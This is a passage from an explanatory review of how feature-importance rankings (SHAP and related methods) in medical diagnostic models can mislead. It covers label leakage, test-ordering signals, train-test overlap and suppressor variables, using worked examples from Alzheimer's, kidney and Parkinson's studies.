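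The features also tend to separate the same groups in the model as in the protocol. Lin and Fukuyama found that the sum of boxes mattered most for the normal and mildly impaired groups, where the protocol requires ratings of 0 and 0.5. In one cluster of mostly mildly impaired people, its average SHAP values were −4.31 for "normal" and +1.19 for "mild impairment". On the model's log scale, this difference cuts the odds of "normal" against "mild impairment" by a factor of about 245. Delayed recall also helped to separate normal from mildly impaired people, as the protocol's recall limits do. The Mini-Mental State Examination helped to separate mild impairment from Alzheimer's disease, the only boundary where the protocol changes the range of scores it allows on that test.

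Even the composite score overlaps with the entry criteria, since it combines delayed recall and the Mini-Mental State Examination with other tests. Lin and Fukuyama attribute the delayed recall score to the Luria-Nebraska battery, but the test in ADNI's protocol comes from the Wechsler Memory Scale. A reader relying on their description could easily miss that delayed recall was one of the entry criteria.

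The overlap is only partial, because the clinicians used their judgement and the ratings for mild impairment and mild Alzheimer's disease can both be 0.5. That may be why the model did worst on Alzheimer's disease, where it found 85% of cases, compared with 95% of the normal group. Lin and Fukuyama wanted to use SHAP values to divide patients into subgroups, not to use the ranking to validate the model. But they also concluded that the rating is a good indicator of which people with mild impairment are at risk of Alzheimer's disease. This doesn't follow, because the model classified people by their current diagnosis, which partly depends on the rating. Finding out who is at risk requires following people with mild impairment to see who gets worse.

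Agreement between models trained on the same labels offers little reassurance, because any competent method would find the same shortcut. Lin and Fukuyama (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, trained a single decision tree, XGBoost and a neural network on the same data. Their accuracies were 92%, 93% and 91%, and all three ranked the sum of boxes first, though they differed on what came next.

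In OASIS, a public collection of brain scans, everyone with a Clinical Dementia Rating above 0 counted as having probable Alzheimer's disease, according to *Reproducible evaluation of classification methods in Alzheimer's disease* (2018). A model given that rating as an input could classify everyone correctly by checking whether it was zero. The study classified people from their scans, so its models had to rely on something other than the rating.

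Studies of chronic kidney disease have the same problem on a larger scale. International guidelines define the disease by abnormalities of kidney structure or function that last at least three months. Doctors mostly rely on albumin in the urine and on the estimated filtration rate, which is calculated from creatinine, age and sex. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found that 122 of its 169 studies classified existing disease, using measurements from about the same time as the diagnosis. Sixty studies used one public dataset of 400 people or a copy of it. The review describes models whose explanations picked out creatinine, filtration rate and haemoglobin, and points out that such a model may be "primarily rediscovering variables closely related to the disease definition itself".

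A program with the single rule "filtration rate below 60" would also rank the right feature first. That program could still be useful, for instance to find hospital patients whose kidney disease is missing from their records. But its ranking would not show that it could detect the disease earlier than the laboratory report does.

Measuring the inputs before the diagnosis is made removes most of the circularity. In 46 of the kidney studies, at least part of the task was to predict a later event, such as a new diagnosis or the start of dialysis. Creatinine is then a legitimate input. Some overlap can remain, because a person who starts with a filtration rate of 62 needs only a small fall to cross the threshold of 60. A model can therefore do well by identifying people who are already close to the threshold.

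Researchers can also estimate how much a model's accuracy depends on incorporation by training it without the suspect inputs. Neurologists diagnose Parkinson's disease largely from a person's movements, such as tremor, stiffness and slowness. Starcke, Spadafora and colleagues trained nine kinds of model on data from 2,105 people, once with these signs and once without them (*The Effect of Data Leakage and Feature Selection on Machine Learning Performance*, 2025). The best models were more than 92% accurate with the signs. Without them, one form of logistic regression labelled 118 of 120 healthy people as having Parkinson's disease.

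That model still had an F1 score of 0.76. The F1 score combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of ill people the model detects, and it ignores how many healthy people the model correctly identifies. If 60% of the people tested are ill, a model that labels everyone ill scores 0.75.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Starcke and colleagues report an accuracy above 92% for a random forest but also 29 false positives on a test set of about 210 people, and these figures can't both be right. They also removed sleep problems and constipation along with the movement signs, although both often appear years before the tremor and could legitimately help an early diagnosis. The second set of models therefore had less information than a real early-detection model would.

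Starcke and colleagues also told a reviewer that they had run no importance analysis on the weaker models, because it wouldn't give clinically meaningful insight. The study therefore measures how incorporation affects accuracy, but not how it affects rankings. Still, the models that use tremor and stiffness would fairly clearly do better on a comparison with the textbook. A neurologist would approve of seeing those signs ranked first, though the models may only be able to recognise people whom a neurologist could diagnose in the consulting room.

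### Traces of what doctors suspected

Hospital records contain measurements of patients, but they also reflect what doctors were thinking, because someone usually had a reason for ordering each blood test.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 272 kinds of laboratory test in the records of all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in one year. For 233 of the tests, a doctor's decision to order the test was alone associated with whether the patient was alive three years later, after adjusting for age, sex and race. Ordering the test was associated with a higher risk of death for 211 of these tests and a lower risk for the other 22, which included tests typical of routine check-ups.

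They then compared how well each test's result and its timing (the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test of the same kind) predicted survival. Timing was more accurate for 118 of 174 tests. The white blood cell count, which rises in infections, is an extreme example.

| When the test took place | Result | Alive after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 4 am | normal | 85.4% |
| 4 pm | abnormally low | 93.0% |
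| 4 pm | abnormally high | 91.4% |
| Less than a day after the previous one | normal | 78.9% |
| At least a year after the previous one | abnormally low | 97.4% |
| At least a year after the previous one | abnormally high | 95.3% |

Patients with normal results at 4 am did worse than patients with abnormal results at 4 pm. Doctors mostly order blood tests in the middle of the night for patients they are worried about.

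A model can pick up this information from the column for a known marker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 emergency patients have sepsis. Lactate, an acid that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, is a known marker of sepsis, and doctors order the test for 80 of the 100 patients with sepsis and 90 of the 900 without it. The lactate column is empty for everyone else. Many tree-based programs treat an empty cell as information, and other programs need the researcher to fill the gap with a fixed value, which a model can learn to recognise. A model that learned only whether a lactate value was present would find 80% of the sepsis cases, correctly rule out sepsis in 90% of the other patients, and have an AUC of 0.85. Lactate would top the importance chart, and a clinician would probably approve of the ranking.

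That model's output reflects the suspicion of the doctor who ordered the test, not the patient's lactate level, so it is of little use to that doctor. If the hospital later started measuring lactate in every emergency patient, the model would flag all 1,000. Similarly, in the pneumonia data, a recorded heart rate of zero meant a normal one, so a model that gave weight to "heart rate" was partly responding to whether anyone had typed in a number.

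Agniel and colleagues think researchers can learn more about patients' health by modeling such signals explicitly instead of ignoring them. Their comparison has limits here because they predicted survival rather than a diagnosis and assessed one laboratory test at a time. Many patient tables also don't record the hour of a test, but almost any table built from hospital records shows whether a test took place.

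Testing sick people more often also affects who gets into a dataset. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, examined the records of 10,000 people who had received anaesthesia. Anaesthetists grade patients' health before an operation. Severely ill patients (grade 4) had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients (grade 1), and almost seven times as many days with medication orders. A researcher who keeps only patients with full records will therefore tend to select the sicker ones. A model trained on them may rank the right markers first and still exaggerate an ordinary patient's risk.

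### The same people in training and test data

A test on held-back patients is informative only if their data didn't influence the model's training. Leakage of information from the test data into training can make a nearly useless model look excellent while its feature ranking stays plausible.

A popular dataset for detecting Parkinson's disease from the voice has 195 recordings from only 31 people, each of whom held a vowel several times. If a researcher splits the recordings at random, nearly everyone will have recordings in both the training set and the test set. The model can then learn to recognise each person's voice and memorise whether that person was ill.

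Ge, Lueck and colleagues (2023), in *Has machine learning over-promised in healthcare?*, rebuilt three published models for this dataset. With the usual random splits, the models had accuracies of 95.6%, 91.8% and 94.5%. These fell to 68.0%, 62.5% and 62.3% when Ge and colleagues kept all of each person's recordings in either the training set or the test set, balanced the number of recordings from patients and controls, and matched the two groups by age and sex.

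Overlap between people accounts for only part of that fall. In the original data, 147 of the 195 recordings came from patients, so a model that always answered "Parkinson's" would be right 75% of the time, compared with 50% after the balancing. The AUC is a better guide because it doesn't depend on the proportion of patients, and it fell from 0.95–0.98 to about 0.70. The smaller sample can't explain much of the fall, because accuracy dropped by only about 5 percentage points when Ge and colleagues threw out recordings at random instead.

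They repeated the exercise on about 59,000 recordings people had made on their phones. The patients were 64 years old on average and the controls 41, so a model could do fairly well by telling old voices from young ones. The AUC was about 0.8 before the corrections and between 0.55 and 0.57 after them, which is close to guessing.

Ge and colleagues didn't examine feature rankings, but ranking the inputs in the smaller dataset could not have exposed the problem. All 22 are measurements of the voice, which Parkinson's disease affects in about 90% of patients, so any five that ranked highest would have had a plausible link to the disease.

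Researchers can leak information from the test data into a model even when no person appears in both the training and test data. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* studies models for detecting schizophrenia from recordings of the brain's electrical activity, with between 386 and 458 features per recording. It compares choosing the best half of the features from the whole dataset with choosing them from the training data alone. When researchers use the whole dataset, the chosen features look good on the test data partly because that data influenced the selection. The kidney review lists the same risk when researchers fill in missing values, rescale columns or create artificial patients to balance the groups before splitting the data.

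### The right markers with the wrong numbers

A model can avoid all of these traps, use the right markers for the right reasons, and still give wrong answers. The invented kidney model did so in the general practice, but this can also happen in the hospital where researchers developed the model.

Suppose the researchers had fitted the kidney model to too few patients, and every number in the formula, including the intercept, came out twice as large as it should be. Every SHAP value would also double, so the feature ranking would stay the same. The order of the patients and the AUC would not change either. But person 5's predicted risk would be 97%, and someone with a true risk of 15% would get a prediction of 3%. Overfitting commonly makes predictions too extreme in this way, and only a calibration check, which compares predicted risks with what happened to patients, would reveal it. Of the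 169 kidney studies, 12 assessed calibration.

Averages can hide a failure in a small group. In the invented model, creatinine had a mean absolute SHAP value of 1.50 and muscle mass 1.20. If the model worked as before for nine people in ten but ignored creatinine in the rest, creatinine's average would fall to 1.35, still in first place. The rest might be a group that was rare in the training data, such as pregnant women, and the model would miss their kidney disease almost as often as if it had no creatinine results for them.

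A single threshold can be wrong for some people. On ADNI's recall test, the normal range starts at 9 for people with 16 or more years of education, at 5 for those with 8 to 15 years, and at 3 for those with less. A model that learned a cut-off of 9 from a mostly university-educated sample would classify a person with seven years of schooling and a score of 4 as impaired, although that score is normal under ADNI's rules. Delayed recall would still correctly rank high.

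Sometimes researchers don't agree on what the marker is supposed to detect. In the OASIS data, the 2018 study counted anyone with a Clinical Dementia Rating above 0 as ill. *Leakage-Controlled Multimodal Learning for Diagnosis and Progression Prediction in Alzheimer's Disease Research* (2026), which used a related dataset called OASIS-2, set the threshold at 1, so it grouped people rated 0.5 with healthy people. If both teams had used the rating as an input, it would have come first in both rankings, but the two models would have classified everyone rated 0.5 differently. These people have the mildest symptoms, and they are the ones a doctor would most want help diagnosing.

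## Why can a marker that does not differ between groups matter to the model, and the reverse?

A ranking can also disagree with clinical knowledge even when the model is sound, as with muscle mass in the invented kidney table. Clinicians mostly know markers from studies comparing their levels in patients and controls. A fitted model instead weights a feature by what it adds to the other features, which depends on how the features vary together within each group. For two markers, a short formula fully describes this effect.

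### The weight of one marker in the presence of another

Suppose a marker follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in both groups, and its mean is higher in patients by D. The log-odds of disease for a person with value x is the logarithm of the ratio of the two bell curves at x, plus a constant for how common the disease is. The squared terms cancel, leaving a straight line:

log-odds = (D / σ²) × x + constant

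Now take two markers, x₁ and x₂, each with a standard deviation of 1 within the groups. Their group differences are d₁ and d₂ (which are then also their Cohen's d), and their correlation within each group is r. The part of marker 2 that marker 1 can't predict is x₂ − r·x₁. Within each group this remainder is independent of marker 1, so the model can add its evidence to that of marker 1. The remainder differs between the groups by d₂ − r·d₁ and has a variance of 1 − r². Putting these into the formula for a single marker gives

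log-odds = d₁·x₁ + [(d₂ − r·d₁) / (1 − r²)] × (x₂ − r·x₁) + constant

Collecting the terms in x₁ and x₂ gives the two weights:

w₁ = (d₁ − r·d₂) / (1 − r²)

w₂ = (d₂ − r·d₁) / (1 − r²)

Bansal and Pepe (2011), in *When Does Combining Markers Improve Classification Performance*, use the same formula to study which markers are worth combining. For normally distributed markers with equal correlation in both groups, no rule separates patients from controls better than one using the formula's weights, and a logistic regression fitted to enough people will produce those weights.

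If r = 0, the weights are d₁ and d₂, so ranking the features by weight gives the same order as ranking them by group difference. Anyone who expects the two rankings to match is in effect assuming that the features are uncorrelated, which is rarely true of measurements on the same body.

In the table, marker 1 is fixed, with d₁ = 1 and r = 0.8, and the group difference of marker 2 varies. The last column is marker 2's share of the total mean absolute SHAP value when half of the people are patients.

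| d₂ | AUC of marker 2 alone | w₁ | w₂ | AUC of both markers | Marker 2's share of SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 2.78 | −2.22 | 0.881 | 42% |
| 0.4 | 0.611 | 1.89 | −1.11 | 0.802 | 35% |
| 0.8 | 0.714 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.760 | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0.760 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.772 | 50% |

Marker 1 alone has an AUC of 0.760. Of the other markers in this table, the one that adds the most to it is useless by itself.

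**No group difference (d₂ = 0).** Marker 1 differs between the groups by 1, with a spread of 1. Subtracting 0.8 times marker 2 leaves the difference at 1, because marker 2 has the same average in both groups, but cuts the spread to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. Cohen's d therefore rises from 1 to 1.67. Muscle mass does this for creatinine in the invented kidney table, where their correlation is 0.99 within each group. Creatinine ranges from 0.7 to 1.1 mg/dL among the controls and from 0.9 to 1.3 among the patients. If we correct everyone to a muscle mass of 26 kg, at 0.035 mg/dL per kilogram, the controls range from 0.87 to 0.93 and the patients from 1.07 to 1.13. The correction removes nearly all the overlap, even though muscle mass alone contains no information about who is ill.

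When marker 2 is slightly higher in patients (d₂ = 0.4), its weight is negative, so it looks protective on a SHAP plot. The weight reflects the difference between patients and controls who have the same level of marker 1. Among controls with a given x₁, marker 2 averages 0.8·x₁. Among patients with the same x₁, it averages 0.4 + 0.8·(x₁ − 1), which is 0.8·x₁ − 0.4. Patients are 0.4 higher than controls overall but 0.4 lower than controls with the same x₁.

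Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, produced this reversal with simulated diabetes data on blood glucose, average blood sugar and body mass index (BMI). A high BMI goes with a higher risk of diabetes, and it did in the simulation when they looked at BMI alone. When they included the two sugar measurements in the calculation, a high BMI received negative SHAP values, which a reader could easily take to mean that being overweight protects against diabetes. The reversed sign for asthma in the pneumonia project indicated a danger, but here the sign reversed even though the data contain no treatment effect, coding error or bias.

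Marker 2 differs greatly between the groups (d₂ = 0.8). Its AUC is 0.714, and with 100 people in each group its p-value would be below one in a million. A textbook could rightly list it as one of the best signs of the disease. The best possible model still gives it no weight, because its group difference is exactly what its correlation with marker 1 predicts. In general, the weight is zero when d₂ = r·d₁.

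### What this means for finding new markers

Bansal and Pepe calculated how much a second marker could add to CA-125, a blood protein that doctors use as a marker of ovarian cancer. Two years before symptoms, CA-125 has an AUC of about 0.7. At a threshold that gives 5% of healthy women a false alarm, it detects 18% of the cancers. Adding an independent marker of the same quality would raise that to only 28%. Adding a marker with no group difference but a correlation of 0.9 with CA-125 would, by their formula, raise it to 52%. Such a marker would have to follow harmless changes in CA-125, such as those during menstruation, without responding to cancer.

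Real candidate markers have mostly been of the less helpful kind. Pinsky and Zhu (2011), in *Building multi-marker algorithms for disease prediction*, used correlation to explain why 27 further markers for ovarian cancer, many of them good on their own, had added little to CA-125. A good marker that is positively correlated with CA-125 is unlikely to add much, whereas a negatively correlated marker always adds something, even if it is poor alone. The second point follows from the formula, because d₂ − r·d₁ can't be zero when r is negative and both differences are positive.

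Researchers commonly shortlist markers by how well each performs alone, so they discard markers that help only in combination before fitting a model. Bansal and Pepe compared this approach with a broader search on simulated data for 250 patients and 250 controls, with 110 markers. When they fitted all pairs of the ten best individual markers, the top pairs had AUCs of about 0.77. Fitting all pairs of the 110 markers also found three pairs with AUCs between 0.82 and 0.94. One marker in each of these three pairs had an AUC of 0.5 to 0.6 alone.

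The broad search did worse on real data. The comparison used antibody measurements from 70 people with colon cancer and 70 without, with half of the people used for training, and was repeated 100 times. The best pair from the broad search beat the best pair from the shortlist in only 22% of the repetitions, because searching thousands of pairs in 70 people turns up many that look good by chance. That share rose to 89% when the dataset was enlarged fifty-fold by copying it and adding a little noise. The increase is weak evidence for the broad search, because if the data were split after copying, as the description suggests, near-copies of the same people were in both the training and test sets, and a pair that looked good by chance in one would have looked good in the other.

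For the agreement argument, how researchers shortlist features matters more than which search method performs best. If they discard every feature that doesn't differ between patients and controls before fitting the model, every feature in the ranking will differ, so finding that the top five do adds no information.

### When the weakest marker ranks first

With only two markers, the order of the ranking is safe. Squaring the numerators of the two weights and subtracting gives

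(d₁ − r·d₂)² − (d₂ − r·d₁)² = (1 − r²) × (d₁² − d₂²)

so the marker with the larger group difference always has the larger weight, provided the unit of each marker is its own standard deviation. With three markers this protection is gone.

Haemoglobin and haematocrit (the fraction of blood volume made up of red cells) are nearly the same measurement. Suppose two such markers have a correlation of 0.95 and each has a group difference of 1, while a third, independent marker has a difference of 0.8. The best weights are 1 / 1.95 = 0.51 for each of the near-duplicates and 0.80 for the independent marker. The mean absolute SHAP values are 0.46, 0.46 and 0.69. The marker with the smallest group difference ranks first because the model splits the weight for one piece of information between the other two.

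If the researchers leave out one of the duplicates, the weight of the other goes from 0.51 to 1.00 and it takes first place, while the AUC falls only from 0.819 to 0.817. A known marker can therefore rank first or second depending on whether the laboratory's export included a near-duplicate column. Adding up the SHAP values of the two duplicates would avoid this here, since their total, 0.92, is more than 0.69, but only if somebody notices that they belong together.

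### Effects that a comparison of averages misses

The models so far have been weighted sums. Tree ensembles and neural networks can also use patterns in which a marker's average is the same in both groups.

Blood potassium that is too high or too low is dangerous to the heart. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people without rhythm disturbances average 4.2 mmol/L, while half of the patients average 3.4 and the other half 5.0, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in all three groups. The patients' overall mean is also 4.2, so a t-test finds no difference, Cohen's d is 0 and the AUC is 0.5. A logistic regression with only a linear term for potassium gives it no weight either. But if a model uses the distance from 4.2 instead, the AUC is 0.855, as good as an ordinary marker with a Cohen's d of 1.5. A tree needs only two splits to learn this, and potassium would then rank high. A clinician would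 find that ranking plausible because potassium's effect on the heart is well known, while the table of group differences would wrongly suggest that potassium is uninformative.

Two markers can be uninformative separately but distinguish patients from controls when combined. Parathyroid hormone raises blood calcium, and in healthy people the hormone rises when calcium falls. An overactive parathyroid gland leaves both high, and an underactive one leaves both low. In a simplified version, each measurement is either high or low, half of the controls have high calcium with low hormone and the other half the reverse, and the two kinds of patient are equally common. High calcium is then as common in patients as in controls, and so is high hormone, but only patients have both high or both low.

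A model that has both measurements can classify everyone correctly. For a patient with two high values, the average output is 0.5. Revealing calcium alone leaves it at 0.5, and revealing the hormone as well takes it to 1. The marker that comes last always gets the whole step, so over the two orders each gets a SHAP value of 0.25. Shuffling either column cuts the accuracy from 100% to 50%. Statisticians call this an interaction: the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. (An algorithm that grows a tree one split at a time may struggle with such a clean case, since no single first split reduces the error. In real data, small imbalances usually give it somewhere to start.)

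Bansal and Pepe studied a milder version, with markers that are correlated in patients but not in controls. The best rule was no longer a weighted sum, and the gains were much larger than from adding an uncorrelated marker. Martin and Haufe also use an interaction to argue that group differences aren't enough. In their example, the outcome is the product of two coin flips, and they state that neither flip is informative alone. This is true if the flips take the values −1 and +1, but not with the values 0 and 1 that they use, because the outcome is then 1 half of the time when the first flip is 1, and never when it is 0.

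A single importance score doesn't show which of these has happened. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, split a feature's contribution to accuracy into what it provides alone, what it provides through interactions, and what it gains or loses through its dependence on other features. In their model of house prices, longitude and latitude have limited use alone but are highly predictive in combination with the other features, because together they identify the location. Distance from the ocean is useful alone, but the other features can replace it.

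The effects of correlation and interaction can also cancel. In one dataset, the outcome is the sum of two independent features. In another, the two features have a correlation of 0.5 and also interact. In both, each feature alone explains 50% of the variation in the outcome, and the two together explain 100%. Someone who saw only these percentages would conclude that the features simply add up in both datasets, which is wrong for the second.

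### Suppressors

Muscle mass in the kidney table is a suppressor variable, a feature unrelated to the disease that improves prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another feature. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give the example of a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a systolic reading of 145 is more alarming at 30 than at 75. A good model has to give age a weight so that it can subtract the blood pressure that is normal for the person's age. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, describe the same effect for a marker whose normal level differs between men and women. The disease is equally common in both sexes, but a clinician who saw sex in the ranking might conclude that one sex gets it more often.

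A suppressor can even rank first. Age shifts the normal level of many measurements, so a model may use it to correct several markers at once. Suppose two markers each differ between patients and controls by 1 standard deviation, have a correlation of 0.8 with age, and are related to each other only through age. Patients and controls have the same age distribution. The best weights are then 2.78 for each marker and −4.44 for age, per standard deviation. Age ranks first, with 42% of the total mean absolute SHAP value, although it is the only one of the three features that doesn't differ between the groups. Removing age would lower the AUC from 0.952 to 0.783.

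Martin and Haufe trace the effect to the structure of cause and effect. In their simplest example, a patient ignores the doctor's request to skip breakfast before a glucose test:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

Carbohydrates average 60 grams with a standard deviation of 25, the noise has a standard deviation of 10, and 15% of people have diabetes. Breakfast and diabetes are independent of each other, but both raise glucose. Once the model knows the glucose level, they become rival explanations for it, so the more someone has eaten, the less need there is for diabetes to explain a high reading. Applying the formula for a single marker to glucose minus 0.4 × carbohydrates gives

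log-odds of diabetes = 0.4 × (glucose − 0.4 × carbohydrates − 109)

A person with a glucose of 125 after eating 20 grams of carbohydrates has a 96% probability of diabetes, but after 60 grams the same reading means a probability of about 3%. The model is right in both cases. A SHAP plot of the model shows large breakfasts lowering the risk of diabetes, but this doesn't mean that eating a larger breakfast helps prevent it.

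### Which importance scores credit a suppressor?

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, answer this question with algebra, so the result doesn't depend on a particular dataset or training run. They assume two normally distributed features, one that is the disease status plus noise and one that is only noise, with a correlation c between the two noises. They derive the best linear rule, which gives the pure-noise feature a non-zero weight whenever c isn't zero, and then work out each explanation method's output for that rule.

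Permutation importance, SHAP and LIME all assign importance to the suppressor. Permutation importance, measured as the increase in squared error, gives it a score of 2α²c²s₁², where α is the weight of the informative feature and s₁ is the standard deviation of that feature's noise. This score is zero only when the correlation c is zero. SHAP assigns importance to the suppressor under either way of averaging over unknown features. LIME explains one prediction by varying the person's values slightly and fitting a simple linear model to the outputs. The rule here is already linear, so LIME approximately returns its weights.

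Three other methods give it exactly zero. One, called Pattern, uses the covariance between each feature and the model's output instead of the feature's weight. The other two use the average output among people who share a given value of the feature. The table applies four of the methods to the earlier pair of markers, with d₁ = 1, d₂ = 0 and r = 0.8.

| Method | Informative marker | Suppressor |
|---|---|---|
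| Mean absolute SHAP value | 2.49 | 1.77 |
| Permutation importance (loss of AUC) | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| LIME (size of weight, up to a common factor) | 2.78 | 2.22 |
| Pattern (covariance with output) | 1.69 | 0 |

Wilming and colleagues argue that looking only at the top of a ranking doesn't solve the problem, since a suppressor can have more than twice the weight of the real marker. In their example the weights are 0.90 and 0.42 (their formula gives 0.44 for the latter). That gap comes mostly from the features' units. The suppressor's standard deviation is only 0.39, and if we multiply each weight by the standard deviation of the noise in its feature, the real marker has the larger value, 0.44 against 0.35. The identity above shows that this is always so with two features. Wilming and colleagues' conclusion still holds for larger models, such as the one in which age came first.

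The proofs cover one linear problem with two features and no interactions. As counterexamples, they refute the belief that a high score implies a relationship with the disease, but they don't show how often real medical rankings contain suppressors. *Scrutinizing XAI* tested explanation methods on more realistic data, using simulated images in which the researchers knew which pixels differed between two classes. Most of the methods couldn't separate those pixels from suppressors, but the classifiers were still linear.

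Haufe and colleagues use this finding to define a requirement called the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives non-zero scores only to features that are statistically associated with the outcome. They regard it as necessary but not sufficient for several common uses of explanations, including checking a model against expert knowledge. Experts often won't expect a suppressor to have a non-zero score, so they may reject a good model because of one. Haufe and colleagues conclude that experts can't use such scores "in a straightforward way to validate or invalidate" a model.

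They extend the criticism to simple models that people can read directly, because logistic regression also gives weight to suppressors. They also extend it to the usual tests of faithfulness, which remove a feature and check whether accuracy drops. Removing a suppressor lowers accuracy, so a method that ranks suppressors highly passes these tests.

Meeting the requirement weakens the agreement argument. For a best linear model, the Pattern scores are proportional to the group differences d₁ and d₂, because multiplying the weights by the covariances reverses the step that produced the weights. Researchers who rank features this way therefore get the same order as if they had ranked them by group difference. Comparing that order with known clinical markers is a reasonable way to check whether these patients differ from these controls in the usual ways, but a t-test could show this without a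 model. Pattern scores are more informative about a poor model, whose output may follow the wrong features.

### Is it a mistake to credit a suppressor?

One reply is that the model does use the suppressor. In the breakfast example, raising the carbohydrate entry from 20 to 60 grams lowers the output from 96% to 3%, so a score of zero for carbohydrates would misdescribe the model.

This reply is based on *True to the Model or True to the Data?* by Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), though they don't discuss suppressors by name. They argue that the right way to compute SHAP values depends on whether the user wants to understand a particular model or the natural process behind the data. For example, a loan applicant turned down by a bank needs to know what the bank's model responds to, whatever the real causes of default. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on loan data, ranked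 each applicant's features by SHAP value and set up to ten of them to the average, one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they used rankings that credited only the features in the model than when they used rankings that also spread credit to correlated features. For a linear model this is almost guaranteed, since a feature's SHAP value in the first kind of ranking is by definition the change in output from setting that feature to its average. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) also advises matching the calculation to the purpose.

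Haufe and colleagues accept part of this. They note that a developer who wants to drop unused columns needs to know exactly which features the model uses, and that no existing method can serve the developer, the physician and the regulator at once. But they also question what "using a feature" means. In one example, the informative feature equals the outcome minus a nuisance, and the nuisance is also available as a separate feature. The best model adds the two features with equal weights, so the nuisance cancels and the output is statistically independent of it. If the nuisance were a person's sex, the model would need a large weight on sex to treat men and women the same. A regulator who saw that weight might demand its removal and so create the bias they wanted to prevent.

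The disagreement is therefore more about which question the user is asking than about what SHAP computes. Someone who compares a ranking with a list of known markers is checking a description of the model against facts about the disease. This does little harm if the features are independent and their effects are linear. Otherwise a sound model can fail the comparison, and the more often sound models fail it, the weaker a match is as evidence that a model is sound.

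Martin and Haufe propose cc-Shapley, a version of the Shapley value meant to keep interactions while giving suppressors no credit. It measures how much a feature reveals about the outcome when the other features are set by intervention rather than observed. In the breakfast example, setting glucose to a given value cuts its link to both breakfast and diabetes, so the two no longer compete to explain the glucose level. Carbohydrates then score zero, and glucose gets the credit for the improvement that knowing about breakfast makes possible. In the simulated diabetes data, a high BMI again indicates a higher risk. On real measurements of eight proteins whose causal relations are known, the method removed a sign reversal for one protein.

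Computing cc-Shapley values requires a correct diagram of which features cause which, and a medical team with a 40-column table will rarely have one. It also requires two fitted models for every feature and every set of other features, which is too many for large tables. A more basic limitation for validation is that the values come from the data, the causal diagram and newly fitted models, not from the diagnostic model being examined. A sound model and a faulty one trained on the same table would therefore get identical scores.

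When an unexpected feature ranks near the top, a clinician has to decide what to do about it. Clark and colleagues point out that if the model uses the feature purely as a suppressor, "correcting" the model is unnecessary and inadvisable, and could make it less accurate. If the feature is a shortcut, such as a ward code, removing it may be essential. Feature attribution alone can't distinguish a suppressor from a shortcut. Comparing the groups on the feature helps somewhat, because a pure suppressor doesn't differ between them, but a feature can be partly a suppressor and partly informative.

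Knowing that a feature is a suppressor doesn't tell you whether the model is safe to use elsewhere either. Muscle mass affects creatinine in every hospital, because muscle produces creatinine. Other suppressors work only locally, for instance when one laboratory machine reads two substances too high on the same days. Suppose that the two markers in the pair with d₂ = 0 are uncorrelated in a new hospital but otherwise have the same distributions as before. The model still subtracts marker 2, which now only adds noise. Its AUC falls from 0.881 to 0.710, below the 0.760 that marker 1 achieves alone. The mean absolute SHAP values depend only on the weights and each marker's own distribution, so they are the same in both hospitals, and marker 2's share is still 42%.

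## What do medical studies find when they compare group differences with model importances?

In the two-marker formulas, there can be a large mismatch between a marker's group difference and its weight in a model. The same mismatch occurs in real medical data, but researchers can also create one by overfitting or hide one by comparing the wrong groups.

### Significant variables and predictive variables

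Genome-wide association studies compare very large numbers of genetic variants between people with and without a disease. They have found many variants with tiny p-values, but these have been disappointing predictors of who will fall ill. *Why significant variables aren't automatically good predictors* (2015) argues that this is a general problem, because significance and predictive value depend on different properties of a variable's distribution. The paper supports this with simulations and a breast cancer dataset that researchers had studied for years. On that dataset, a method that searches for predictive variables without relying on significance cut the classification error from 30% to 8%. The method probably differs from earlier ones in other ways too, so ignoring p-values may not explain all of the improvement.

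*Inference and Prediction Diverge in Biomedicine* (2020) uses linear models both to identify variables that contribute significantly and to find the set of variables that predicts best. When a model could predict even slightly, some variables were usually significant too, but finding significant variables didn't guarantee that a model could predict.

A significance cut-off can keep variables with very small effects in large datasets and discard useful ones in small datasets, according to *Variable selection for causal inference, prediction, and descriptive research*, a review of advice on choosing variables. For example, a marker with a Cohen's d of 0.8 has a respectable AUC of 0.71. With ten patients and ten controls, a difference of that size gives a p-value of about 0.09, so a researcher who kept only significant features would discard the marker.

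Adding extra significant variables to a model may not help either. In *A Combination of Indoor Localization and Wearable Sensor–Based Physical Activity Recognition*, researchers used sensors to track the movements of older people in rehabilitation. The model with the highest AUC, 0.84, used a single feature, how energetically people moved in their own rooms, and extra significant variables didn't improve the predictions.

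### Choosing brain measurements by p-value

Brain scans produce far more measurements than a study has participants, so researchers often use group differences to decide which measurements to give a model. In *Hybrid multivariate pattern analysis combined with extreme learning machine*, Nguyen, Ryu and colleagues (2019) did this with scans of brain activity at rest from two cohorts. The ADNI cohort had 33 people with Alzheimer's disease and 31 controls, and the cohort from a Korean hospital had 81 people with the disease and 152 controls. They ran a t-test on every voxel (a small cube of the scan) and kept those that differed between the groups. They then chose among the remaining voxels with a second method that evaluated them together.

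The loosest p-value threshold tested for the first step performed best. Using both steps also worked better than using t-tests alone. Both results suggest that voxels with modest group differences were useful in combination and that a strict threshold would have removed them.

Nguyen and colleagues' best accuracy for detecting Alzheimer's disease was 98.86% in the ADNI cohort and 98.70% in the Korean one. They ran the t-tests only on the training data, which avoids one common source of leakage. But they tested many combinations of scan measures, selection methods and classifiers on the same 64 people, so the highest accuracies are probably partly due to luck, as is the ranking of the thresholds.

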